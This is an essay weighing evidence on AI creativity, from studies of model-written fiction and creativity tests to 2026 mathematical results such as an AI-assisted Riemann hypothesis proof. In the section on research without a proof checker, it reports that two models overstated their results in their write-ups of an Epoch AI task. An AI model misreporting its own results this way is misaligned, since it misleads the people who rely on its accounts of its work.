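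One of these low-perplexity phrases was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers." A judge praised it for connecting writing with the body and for hinting at what was to come. GPT-5 described a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs". This wording is very rare, but a judge thought it made no sense in context. The measure depends only on the words within a phrase, so it doesn't capture the surprise of a plain sentence in an unexpected place. A critic could therefore still argue that creative ideas are improbable even when their wording is not.

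Rare phrases made sense in context about as often as common ones in the human passages, but less often in the models' passages. With each standard deviation increase in rarity, the odds that a phrase made sense fell by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2. This resembles the trade-off that Cropley thought no language model could avoid, and it was stronger in the larger model. The estimates for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 pointed the same way, but they were based on five passages from each model and could easily be due to chance. Saakyan and colleagues also had no access to those models' training data, so they could only roughly estimate how rare the phrases were.

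For each of the four models, the odds of a phrase being judged creative were between 50% and 59% of the odds for a human phrase. This was a demanding comparison, because the *New Yorker* is one of the most prestigious magazines for fiction. The models also worked from a summary of somebody else's story, whereas the human authors chose their own material.

### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Humanity’s Salieri*, proposed measuring creativity by how little of a text someone could rebuild from pieces of existing web pages. Their program searches a collection of 900 million web documents for runs of words that also appear in the text. For a minimum length L, a word is unique if it does not belong to any matching run of L or more words. The share of unique words is U_L, and the Creativity Index adds these shares, usually for lengths from 5 to 12:

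Creativity Index = U₅ + U₆ + … + U₁₂

Suppose a text has 20 words and the only match is a run of seven. Then 13 of the 20 words are unique at minimum lengths of 5, 6 and 7, a share of 0.65, and every word is unique at the five longer lengths. The index is 3 × 0.65 + 5 × 1 = 6.95, out of a maximum of 8. If the matching run had 12 words instead, the share would be 0.4 at all eight lengths and the index would be 3.2.

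Lu and colleagues compared professional authors and famous speakers with GPT-3, ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and OLMo. The humans' index was 52% higher for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches, averaging 66%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. Post-training on human preferences lowered the models' index by 30%, but by only 9% when the search also counted close paraphrases as matches. This suggests post-training made the models' wording more conventional but changed their content less.

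GPT-4 had learned from newer web pages than those in the collection, so its index would have been too high. Lu and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's novels with text written by three other models, and human novels scored 30% higher than GPT-4's. This measures how much GPT-4 differs from other models, not from what people had written before, so human novels would probably have an advantage even if GPT-4's wording were completely new to human readers.

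The index also measures only originality of wording, not whether a text makes sense. A random string of words would probably get the maximum score, since hardly any five-word sequence in it would appear on the web. Old-fashioned language can raise the score too. Classic literature scored 22% higher than young adult fiction, but Lu and colleagues note that older English is harder to rebuild from modern web pages. The human texts in their study also came from fairly good writers.

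### Perplexity and ratings of whole stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared such measures with the opinions of 115 readers. The study used 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 20 written by each of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Without knowing who had written them, readers rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, including surprise, novelty and value.

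The Creativity Index had a correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity. Perplexity, calculated with a Llama 3 base model, had weak negative correlations with almost all the ratings. The strongest was −0.23, with how effectively the story achieved its aim. If anything, readers slightly preferred the more predictable text.

Yet readers who found a story surprising also tended to find it creative. This supports the critics' first premise, that creative work is surprising, but is evidence against using average word probability to measure surprise. A story can have an astonishing ending written in ordinary words, and unusual names or spelling mistakes can increase perplexity without making the plot less predictable.

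The correlations might have been stronger with better data. Each story had only about two ratings on average, so one reader's taste could change its score a lot. Most readers were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in Italian translation, so some may have judged different words from those the programs scored.

These results are compatible with those of Saakyan and colleagues, whose judges assessed single phrases. One striking phrase has little effect on the average perplexity of a 400-word story. The judges also excluded phrases that made no sense, whereas nonsense and invention both raise perplexity.

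Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, propose measuring a model's creativity by the quality of its answers when the request, the answer or both are unusual. They measure rarity as the share of four-word sequences that do not appear in the Pile, a large collection of text. They sorted 244 examples from a creative-writing test into five groups by rarity and ranked models by the quality of their answers within each group. They then compared the rankings with one from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

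The agreement was between 0.06 and 0.15 for the three more familiar groups, and 0.39 and 0.33 for the two rarest, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Unusual examples were therefore better at identifying the models whose creative writing people preferred. But they may only be identifying the more capable models, because the site's creative-writing ranking closely follows its overall ranking. A set of questions not designed to test creativity produced a similar pattern.

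They also tested methods meant to make models more creative, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of these methods made the text rarer but worse. Doubling the temperature raised rarity by 37% and cut quality by 56%. A decoding rule called min-p, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one, raised quality by 12% but made the text 16% less rare. Pushing small models towards improbable text, then, does not easily make them more creative. However, an automatic scorer judged the quality, and larger models might respond differently.

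### Stories judged by different readers

Whether people or models write more creative stories depends partly on who is judging. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas) compared stories by 60 people and 60 models. The stories could be up to five sentences long and had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Both groups were told to avoid the obvious plot, which for those words was posting a letter. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and many smaller ones, all from 2024 or earlier.

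The trained judges were two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience. The untrained judges were 96 people recruited online. Three language models also rated the stories. The table shows average ratings on a five-point scale.

| Judges | Creativity, human stories | Creativity, model stories | Surprise, human stories | Surprise, model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 3.58 | 2.33 | 3.20 | 1.68 |
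| Untrained | 2.45 | 3.65 | 2.21 | 2.96 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 2.01 | 3.74 |

The groups disagreed even about which stories were surprising. The trained judges gave higher creativity ratings to stories that differed most in meaning from others written with the same three words. The untrained judges and the language models gave those stories lower creativity ratings and favoured stories with a wider variety of words. The untrained judges may have done so because they liked the models' elaborate prose, since the models' stories were both wordier and more alike.

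Ismayilzada and colleagues attribute the disagreement to expertise, but it could also come from how much each group read. The trained judges rated all 431 stories the researchers kept. The untrained judges gave five ratings to each of 273 stories, or about 14 stories per person. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in the models' stories. Someone who has read hundreds of them is bound to expect it, but it may seem fresh to someone who has read 14. Researchers could separate expertise from familiarity by giving all 431 stories to a new group of untrained readers.

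The judges also had to guess whether a person or an AI had written each story. The trained judges were right 94% of the time and the untrained judges 81%, so their opinions of AI could have affected their ratings. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes an experiment in which readers often preferred AI stories until they learned that AI had written them. Since the text hadn't changed, the shift might reflect prejudice, or the view that creative writing should express a person's experience.

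*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) defends using untrained raters, arguing that ordinary readers are the audience for most creative writing. It also acknowledges evidence that experts give more reliable ratings and still rate expert-written stories as more creative than AI stories. Both groups can be right if they are answering different questions. Untrained readers can tell us whether a story surprises its usual audience, while people who have read widely can better judge whether it is new to literature.

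Ordinary readers saw no clear difference between stories by the newer models that Tutone and colleagues tested and stories by Reddit writers. On average, they rated the models' stories 3.27 for creativity and the Reddit writers' stories 3.16, a difference well within the range of chance. They rated the Reddit writers' stories slightly higher for surprise, at 3.20 compared with 3.07, but this could also be due to chance. The models matched people who post stories on a public forum, which is a lower standard than the fiction in the *New Yorker*.

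Experts can admire writing that a model produced by prediction. *Fabula* (2026) reports that people have found untuned models' prose inferior and complained about clichés and predictable endings. But it also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models further on particular authors' works. The resulting short prose imitated those authors well enough to succeed with highly trained judges who did not know its origin. However, imitating an author's style is different from inventing one.

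### Language models as judges

Researchers often use language models to rate creative work because human ratings are slow and expensive. Tutone and colleagues used Llama 3.3, which gave every model-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity. Its surprise ratings for the human stories had a correlation of only 0.01 with the readers' ratings. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a language model and a human reviewer compared 30 pairs of texts. They agreed on which was better written for only 40% of the pairs, though a reviewer could also call a pair a tie.

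Saakyan and colleagues had more success with a narrower task, in which they gave GPT-5 some examples and asked it to find the novel phrases in a passage. It did about four times as well as random selection by a standard measure of accuracy. When it rated pairs of passages from another study, its novelty scores also predicted experts' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did. It was much worse at finding phrases that did not make sense in context. A model with that weakness will tend to overrate strange text, so there is reason for caution in using language models to score surprise or quality in creativity experiments.

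### Tests of words and ideas

The largest comparison of people and models is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026). It used the Divergent Association Task, which asks participants to list unrelated words and measures how far apart the words are in meaning, so it needs no human judges. The study compared answers from 100,000 people with 500 from each model, including models released as late as June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but the top half of the people had a higher average than any model, and the top quarter and top tenth scored higher still.

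This comparison favours the people. The researchers chose the top tenth of people by their scores on this same test, so some got in partly by luck, but for each model they averaged all 500 answers. It would be fairer to retest the top tenth, or to compare the best human answers with the best tenth of a model's answers. As it is, we can't tell whether the best people are more creative than the models or only scored higher because the researchers selected the best answers on one side.

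The test's scoring is a bigger problem, since lists of random nouns score higher than any family of models that Nakajima and colleagues tried. Raising GPT-4's temperature raised its average score above 72% of the human scores, but more random word choice could produce that improvement by itself. The test also scores each list separately, so a model can score well while giving almost the same list every time. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, whereas the most common word in the human lists, "car", appeared in only 1.4%.

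Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also compared haikus and film synopses written by people with those written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The human texts covered a wider range of meanings, which is evidence that they were more varied, but not that they were better.

Models have done better on tests of ideas. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, partly because poor answers were more common among people. The best human ideas were still at least as good as the chatbots'.

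Some of the models' advantage on such tests comes from the way they write. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025) used automatic tools to score the originality of answers from seven models and 30 people. The models' answers scored about 1.46 standard deviations higher. When the researchers reworded these answers to be less verbose while keeping the ideas, the gap fell to 0.80, so style accounted for nearly half of the advantage.

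*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 on the same kind of task and found that different companies' models increasingly suggested similar uses for an object. An idea that seems original compared with the ideas of 30 people may therefore be one that millions of users could get from almost any chatbot.

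### Twenty-eight studies combined

In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The average for AI compared with people was −0.05, a tiny difference in favour of people that could easily be due to chance.

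The results behind that average differed widely between tasks. In creative writing, AI scored 0.72 standard deviations below people, so a typical AI text would rank below about three quarters of the human ones if the scores followed a bell curve. On the test of unusual uses for objects, it scored 0.86 standard deviations above them. Averaging such results makes little sense, because a person can think of many uses for a brick without being able to write a good story.

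The average also depends heavily on a few papers. Of the 100 comparisons between AI and people, 52 came from one paper and 12 from another, which included early chatbots such as Alpaca and Dolly. Holzner and colleagues checked their result by removing one comparison at a time, which would not reveal the influence of a paper that contributed 52. A statistical correction for missing studies changed the average to 0.36 in favour of AI. That method assumes that unpublished studies cause lopsided results, but here the cause could be real differences between tasks and models.

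Holzner and colleagues also compared people who worked with AI to people who worked alone. The individual work of those who used AI was 0.27 standard deviations better, but their ideas as a group were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity result comes from only six comparisons and does not cover AI working by itself. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five sets of ideas from people and from GPT-3 or GPT-4 working alone, and the AI ideas were less diverse in all five.

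About half of the comparisons in the review used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and its search for studies ended in May 2025. The best evidence on models from late 2026 comes from the tests by Schapiro and colleagues, in which nearly every model beat the volunteers at connecting unrelated things. Those tests did not include story writing, and the studies of stories used older models, so neither shows whether experts would still prefer human fiction to fiction by the newest models.

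## What AI discoveries in mathematics and science show about novelty

Mathematics is a good place to test Thomas Wolf's view that systems built on next-word prediction will not find truths that nobody expected. A computer can check whether a proof follows from its premises, whereas no test would settle a disagreement about a story.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. One way to state it uses the von Mangoldt sum, a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to a number X. The sum comes close to X, and the hypothesis says that the error is never much larger than √X, which is a million when X is a trillion.

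On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and announced the next day that every step was valid.

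*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge described the work. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas from a much simpler problem and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the actual problem. Claude then took over more and more of the work until, in Alpöge's words, it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

His example involves a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. To show that only a few points satisfy an equation, you construct a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at each of them. For example, (x − 3)⁵ has a zero of multiplicity five at x = 3, which counts as five zeros. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros counted this way, so if each point counts as ten, there are at most 100 points.

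Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, so whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of it. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using √X links for a von Mangoldt sum up to X, or a million when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

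This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but it does not give Claude all the credit, since Alpöge chose the plan. His timeline begins with a result related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so part of what he brought to the plan may have come from an OpenAI model.

Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the proof's conclusion did not surprise them. Its date astonished people. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come with AI's help in 2050. Claude itself gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of success within a 40-day window, so success carried about 11 bits of surprise. But that surprise was about the speed of AI progress, and a routine proof on the same day would have caused just as much. The length of the chain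 is better evidence of a surprising idea, because it amazed a specialist who was following the argument as it developed.

### Unexpected answers and borrowed tricks

Sometimes the answer contradicted what experts believed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a proposed limit on how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) explains that an elegant arrangement of points had convinced most mathematicians that nobody could do much better, so they generally tried to prove the conjecture. The model found a better arrangement using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. An expert in that branch could probably have found it too, but had no particular reason to look.

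Wolf thought next-word prediction would not make this kind of discovery. The conclusion was true, although the people who knew most about the problem considered it unlikely.

The clearest case of a model supplying the main ideas comes from computer science. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the smallest possible total length. A method known since the 1990s finds one in time proportional to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that is just as fast and makes no random choices. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the work.

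Researchers have good reason to keep the credit for their ideas, so when they credit a model with one, the statement deserves some weight. Such statements have not become a formality. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the new method and addresses a related problem, credits the same model and an earlier one only with help on some proofs and with the writing.

Mathematicians have also recognised their own ideas in a model's work. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses to the hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. In it, Roman Sauer described a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric object with one from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. It appeared in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that he said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

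In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity, because it put a familiar trick to unfamiliar uses. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* observes that a language model's argument that seems clever at first often has precedents, but that a lot of good human mathematics also consists of combining existing techniques. A critic who denies that such work is creative would have to say the same of Sauer's earlier papers, which used the trick in unexpected contexts.

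### Whether the discoveries are mostly counterexamples

A few famous cases might give a misleading picture of what models can do. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

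Some mathematicians suspected that the models were mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that disproves a general claim, so a program might find one by trying many candidates, without a deep idea. The Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed, was disproved in roughly this way. The counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among the many possibilities.

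Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, noted in August that almost all the most famous problems models had solved by then were solved with counterexamples. He also showed that it is hard to define a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, which means there is a number N beyond which the rule never fails. Producing such an N refutes the claim that every N has an exception beyond it. By the simplest definition, then, Vinogradov found a counterexample, yet everyone regards his result as a theorem, because the difficulty lay in proving something about every odd number beyond N.

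The later figures do not support the suspicion. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with about a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a similar share for OpenAI's October release, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results. These counts depend on where Gowers's line is drawn, but moving it would change the human figure as well. The unit distance result shows that finding a counterexample can take a real idea, so a high share of counterexamples would not have shown that the models lacked real ideas.

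OpenAI obtained its 372 results by posing about 4,000 problems to the model, so it failed on roughly nine out of ten. It solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs, and another 14 needed repairs. The failures don't make the successful proofs less valid, but they matter for judging how reliably a model can produce something new.

### How a reward for correctness selects ideas

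The argument from improbability is about a model that writes whatever is most likely to come next. Developers now also have models attempt problems that a program can check, then train them to make the correct attempts more probable.

The post-training formula, p × e^(r/β), shows why rewarding correct answers differs from training on people's preferences. If the reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the probability of each correct answer rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the wrong ones. A model that started out right once in a thousand attempts will then be right about 96% of the time.

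A reward for correctness multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, however improbable the answer was, so it lacks the raters' bias towards familiar text. It does not favour originality either. If a conventional proof was ten times as likely as an ingenious one before training, it will still be ten times as likely afterwards. In practice the conventional proof may gain more, because training can reward only the attempts the model makes, and it attempts the ingenious proof less often.

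Long reasoning adds a kind of selection within a single answer, because a model can reach a contradiction and try another approach. A program can also generate many proofs and check each one with Lean, which is Campbell's variation and selection with an extremely reliable selector. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. They also have to choose a problem worth solving, because Lean accepts any valid proof, including a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

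A result from August 2026 shows why an independent check is useful. Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That attempt failed, but it produced a different result about the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic says Claude was sceptical of the finding at first, but a version of the proof in Lean passed the standard check. A procedure that kept only results the model was confident in might have discarded this one.

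But the October results cannot have come mainly from selecting among finished proofs. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took, on average, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. A model that used 20 million tokens to write separate drafts of 10,000 tokens each would produce 2,000 drafts, and choosing one of them supplies at most 11 bits of information. If valid proofs appeared much less often than once in 2,000 drafts, the model would usually have failed.

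Mathematicians had failed to find these proofs for years, but the model's chance of writing some valid proof cannot have been tiny. This is what defenders mean when they say "probable" has two senses.

### Whether this training creates new solutions

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues challenged the idea that rewards for correct answers teach a model new ways to solve problems. They compared base models with versions that had received this training, using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, then

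pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the models more likely to produce some solutions the base models could already find, but left them unable to find some others.

For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first figure to 90% but reduces the second to zero. On a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has an average chance of about 96% of solving a problem at least once, while the trained model's average is 50% because it never solves the second problem.

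The finding means that this training can narrow a model's range in mathematics, as other post-training does in fiction. But it does not show that a trained model can never produce anything new. Language models normally give every token a probability above zero, so in principle a base model can write any text, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Random typing could also produce any text, so the important question is whether a model would ever write a given text in practice.

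Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and a base model finds each step with probability 0.1. Its chance of completing the proof in one attempt is 10⁻²⁰, so a program making a million attempts a second would need about three million years on average to find it. If training on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the chance of completing the proof in one attempt becomes 12%. The base model could already produce every step, but in practice it would never have produced the whole proof. Comparisons of the model before and after training that stop after a few hundred or a few thousand attempts cannot detect this kind of change unless they include problems that the base model practically never solves.

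Other researchers tested the conclusion later in 2025, with mixed results. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where that model had been weak. In *The Invisible Leash*, Fang Wu and colleagues found that such training could add correct solutions but generally lost more than it added.

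Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k counts a correct answer as a success even if the reasoning behind it is faulty, which can happen when a model tries a problem hundreds of times. When they counted only attempts with both a correct answer and sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead at high values of k. The objection doesn't apply to formal proofs, because checking a proof means checking its reasoning.

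The experiments show that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee variety, so a developer who wants unusual proofs may have to reward them separately. The experiments don't establish how often training produces methods that the base model would practically never have used.

### Research without a proof checker

Much of science has no automatic checker like Lean, and models have done worse there. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI systems. Researchers had recently found a good one, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they had already been exposed to the method.

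This is strong evidence for the critics, because somebody had already shown that a better method could be found. But it does not show how a typical researcher would have done. Epoch AI used a method that people had noticed because it worked, and many researchers had presumably tried other ideas that did not. One of those researchers might also have failed with the same budget and deadline.

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, found that AI agents' solutions to ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions were more novel than those of human medal winners but performed worse. The agents were built on GPT-5 and the smaller open model Qwen3-32B, and each ran for up to eight hours and could complete at most ten solutions. The researchers compared the agents' work with between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions per competition. GPT-5 looked at the most similar human solutions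 and rated the novelty of each new one from 0 to 4.

A model that could only repeat the most typical human answer would have shown the opposite fault. But the comparison probably exaggerates the agents' novelty. The medal-winning solutions date from after the competitions ended, when people could study one another's methods, so they were likely to resemble the public solutions. GPT-5 was also judging work it had partly written. Its ratings agreed fairly well with people's, with a correlation of 0.73, but that test measured how far each solution differed from earlier ones in the same run, which is a different question.

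The contrast with mathematics is what we would expect if discovery depends on selecting the right ideas. A model trained on mathematics can have a great many attempts checked definitively, while Bhushan and colleagues' agents got at most ten scores. Machine-learning experiments are also slow, and luck can affect their results. If a model also misjudges its own results, as in Epoch AI's test, it cannot tell which of its unusual ideas to pursue, so it may discover little despite producing many of them.

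### Correct proofs that nobody understands

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

If they are right, a proof that Lean accepts may still lack much of what mathematicians want from a proof. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released it without a conventional paper. In August, Alpöge had used Claude to write a paper of nearly 100 pages showing that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means roughly that calculus with complex numbers works consistently everywhere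 on it. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "so poorly written" that it would give readers trouble.

This is a better objection than the claim that the proofs are not new, since people who raise it accept that the proofs are new but question their value. It also explains why counting solved problems can mislead. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of understanding because people could hardly do it without developing ideas that others could use.

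People may later come to understand some of what they don't understand now. Alpöge expected others to simplify the Riemann proof almost at once, and within five days a 76,000-line version had appeared, less than half a per cent of the original length. Sauer recognised his own trick in two solutions within days of their release, so he evidently understood something of how they worked. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) had no doubt that "if and when" mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of the October papers, they could do new things with them, some of practical use, though much depends on whether people make the effort to understand them.

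### Whether any result is transformational

Franceschelli and Musolesi could accept every discovery described so far without changing their position, because their 2026 paper denies agents only transformational creativity.

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish three ways of going beyond known examples, which can be illustrated with numbers. Someone who has seen only 2 and 3 interpolates by thinking of 2.5 and extrapolates by thinking of 4. Both new numbers lie on the same line as 2 and 3. Thinking of the square root of −1 requires adding a second dimension, as mathematicians did when they introduced complex numbers. Franceschelli and Musolesi call this third way hyperpolation and hold that current models cannot do it.

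They also argue that the models lack creative abduction, which means inventing a new law to explain observations. One of their examples is a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 discovered. The model worked out some simpler expressions, found a pattern in them and proposed a general formula. They class this as induction and extrapolation, because the model generalised from cases without changing the terms physicists used to describe them.

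The mathematical results of 2026 largely fit their description. People had posed the problems, often decades earlier, and had defined the terms. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who wrote that formulating a problem "is often more essential than its solution". A system could solve every problem people gave it without ever formulating an important one itself.

Franceschelli and Musolesi's explanation of the limit, that a model of human language can only sample from within that language, is weaker than their description of the results. They make an exception for models that fine-tuning has pushed away from the human pattern, and training with rewards for correctness can have that effect. In their earlier paper, they had suggested that much of the apparent creativity of language models was novelty "in the eye of the beholder", new to the reader but not to history.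 That description does not fit a proof of a statement that had been open since 1859, which is new to history as well.

As examples of transformational results, they suggest a new programming paradigm, an unprecedented artistic style or a new non-Euclidean geometry. They doubt that anybody can design a general test for such results, since inventing the test would itself require a transformational idea. For a particular past discovery, one could train a model only on earlier text and see whether it makes the same discovery. For instance, one could see whether a model trained only on text from before 1829 drops Euclid's fifth axiom, as Lobachevsky did in print that year. Epoch AI's test had a similar design on a much smaller scale. However, so little text survives from before 1829 that a model might fail only because it had learned too little.

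A proof in Lean could be transformational even though the checker enforces the existing rules of logic. The rules that matter for Boden are those of a style of thought, such as which objects people study and which methods they consider, and a proof could change these. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians began to study groups, which are abstract systems of symmetries, and this changed the questions that algebraists asked. Lean can express groups without any change to its own rules, so a standard that required new rules of logic would wrongly exclude this change.

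The Riemann proof is the most plausible candidate for transformational creativity. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the problem because a solution would need either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between areas. Only the first would clearly be transformational. Alpöge's description sounds more like the second, since he calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's and says it brings together much existing number theory. The chain of √X theta lifts looks like an extraordinary use of a known operation.

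*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* stated in August that no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, but predicted that one eventually would. The Riemann proof appeared three months later and is far larger than anything considered there, so it could contain such a framework. Four days after the proof's release, Williams reported that it was too long, broad and rough to tell whether it contained ideas that would be useful elsewhere.

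So far no result clearly qualifies, and Franceschelli and Musolesi's limit still holds after a year in which AI passed many others. Evidence against it might come from what mathematicians do next. AlphaGo's move 37 obeyed every rule of Go and still changed how people played. If number theorists begin to study long chains of theta lifts for their own sake, and ask questions they could not have asked before November 2026, the proof will have changed the field as well as solved a problem in it. Mathematicians would then have to decide how much of that change to credit to Claude and how much to Alpöge, who chose the direction.
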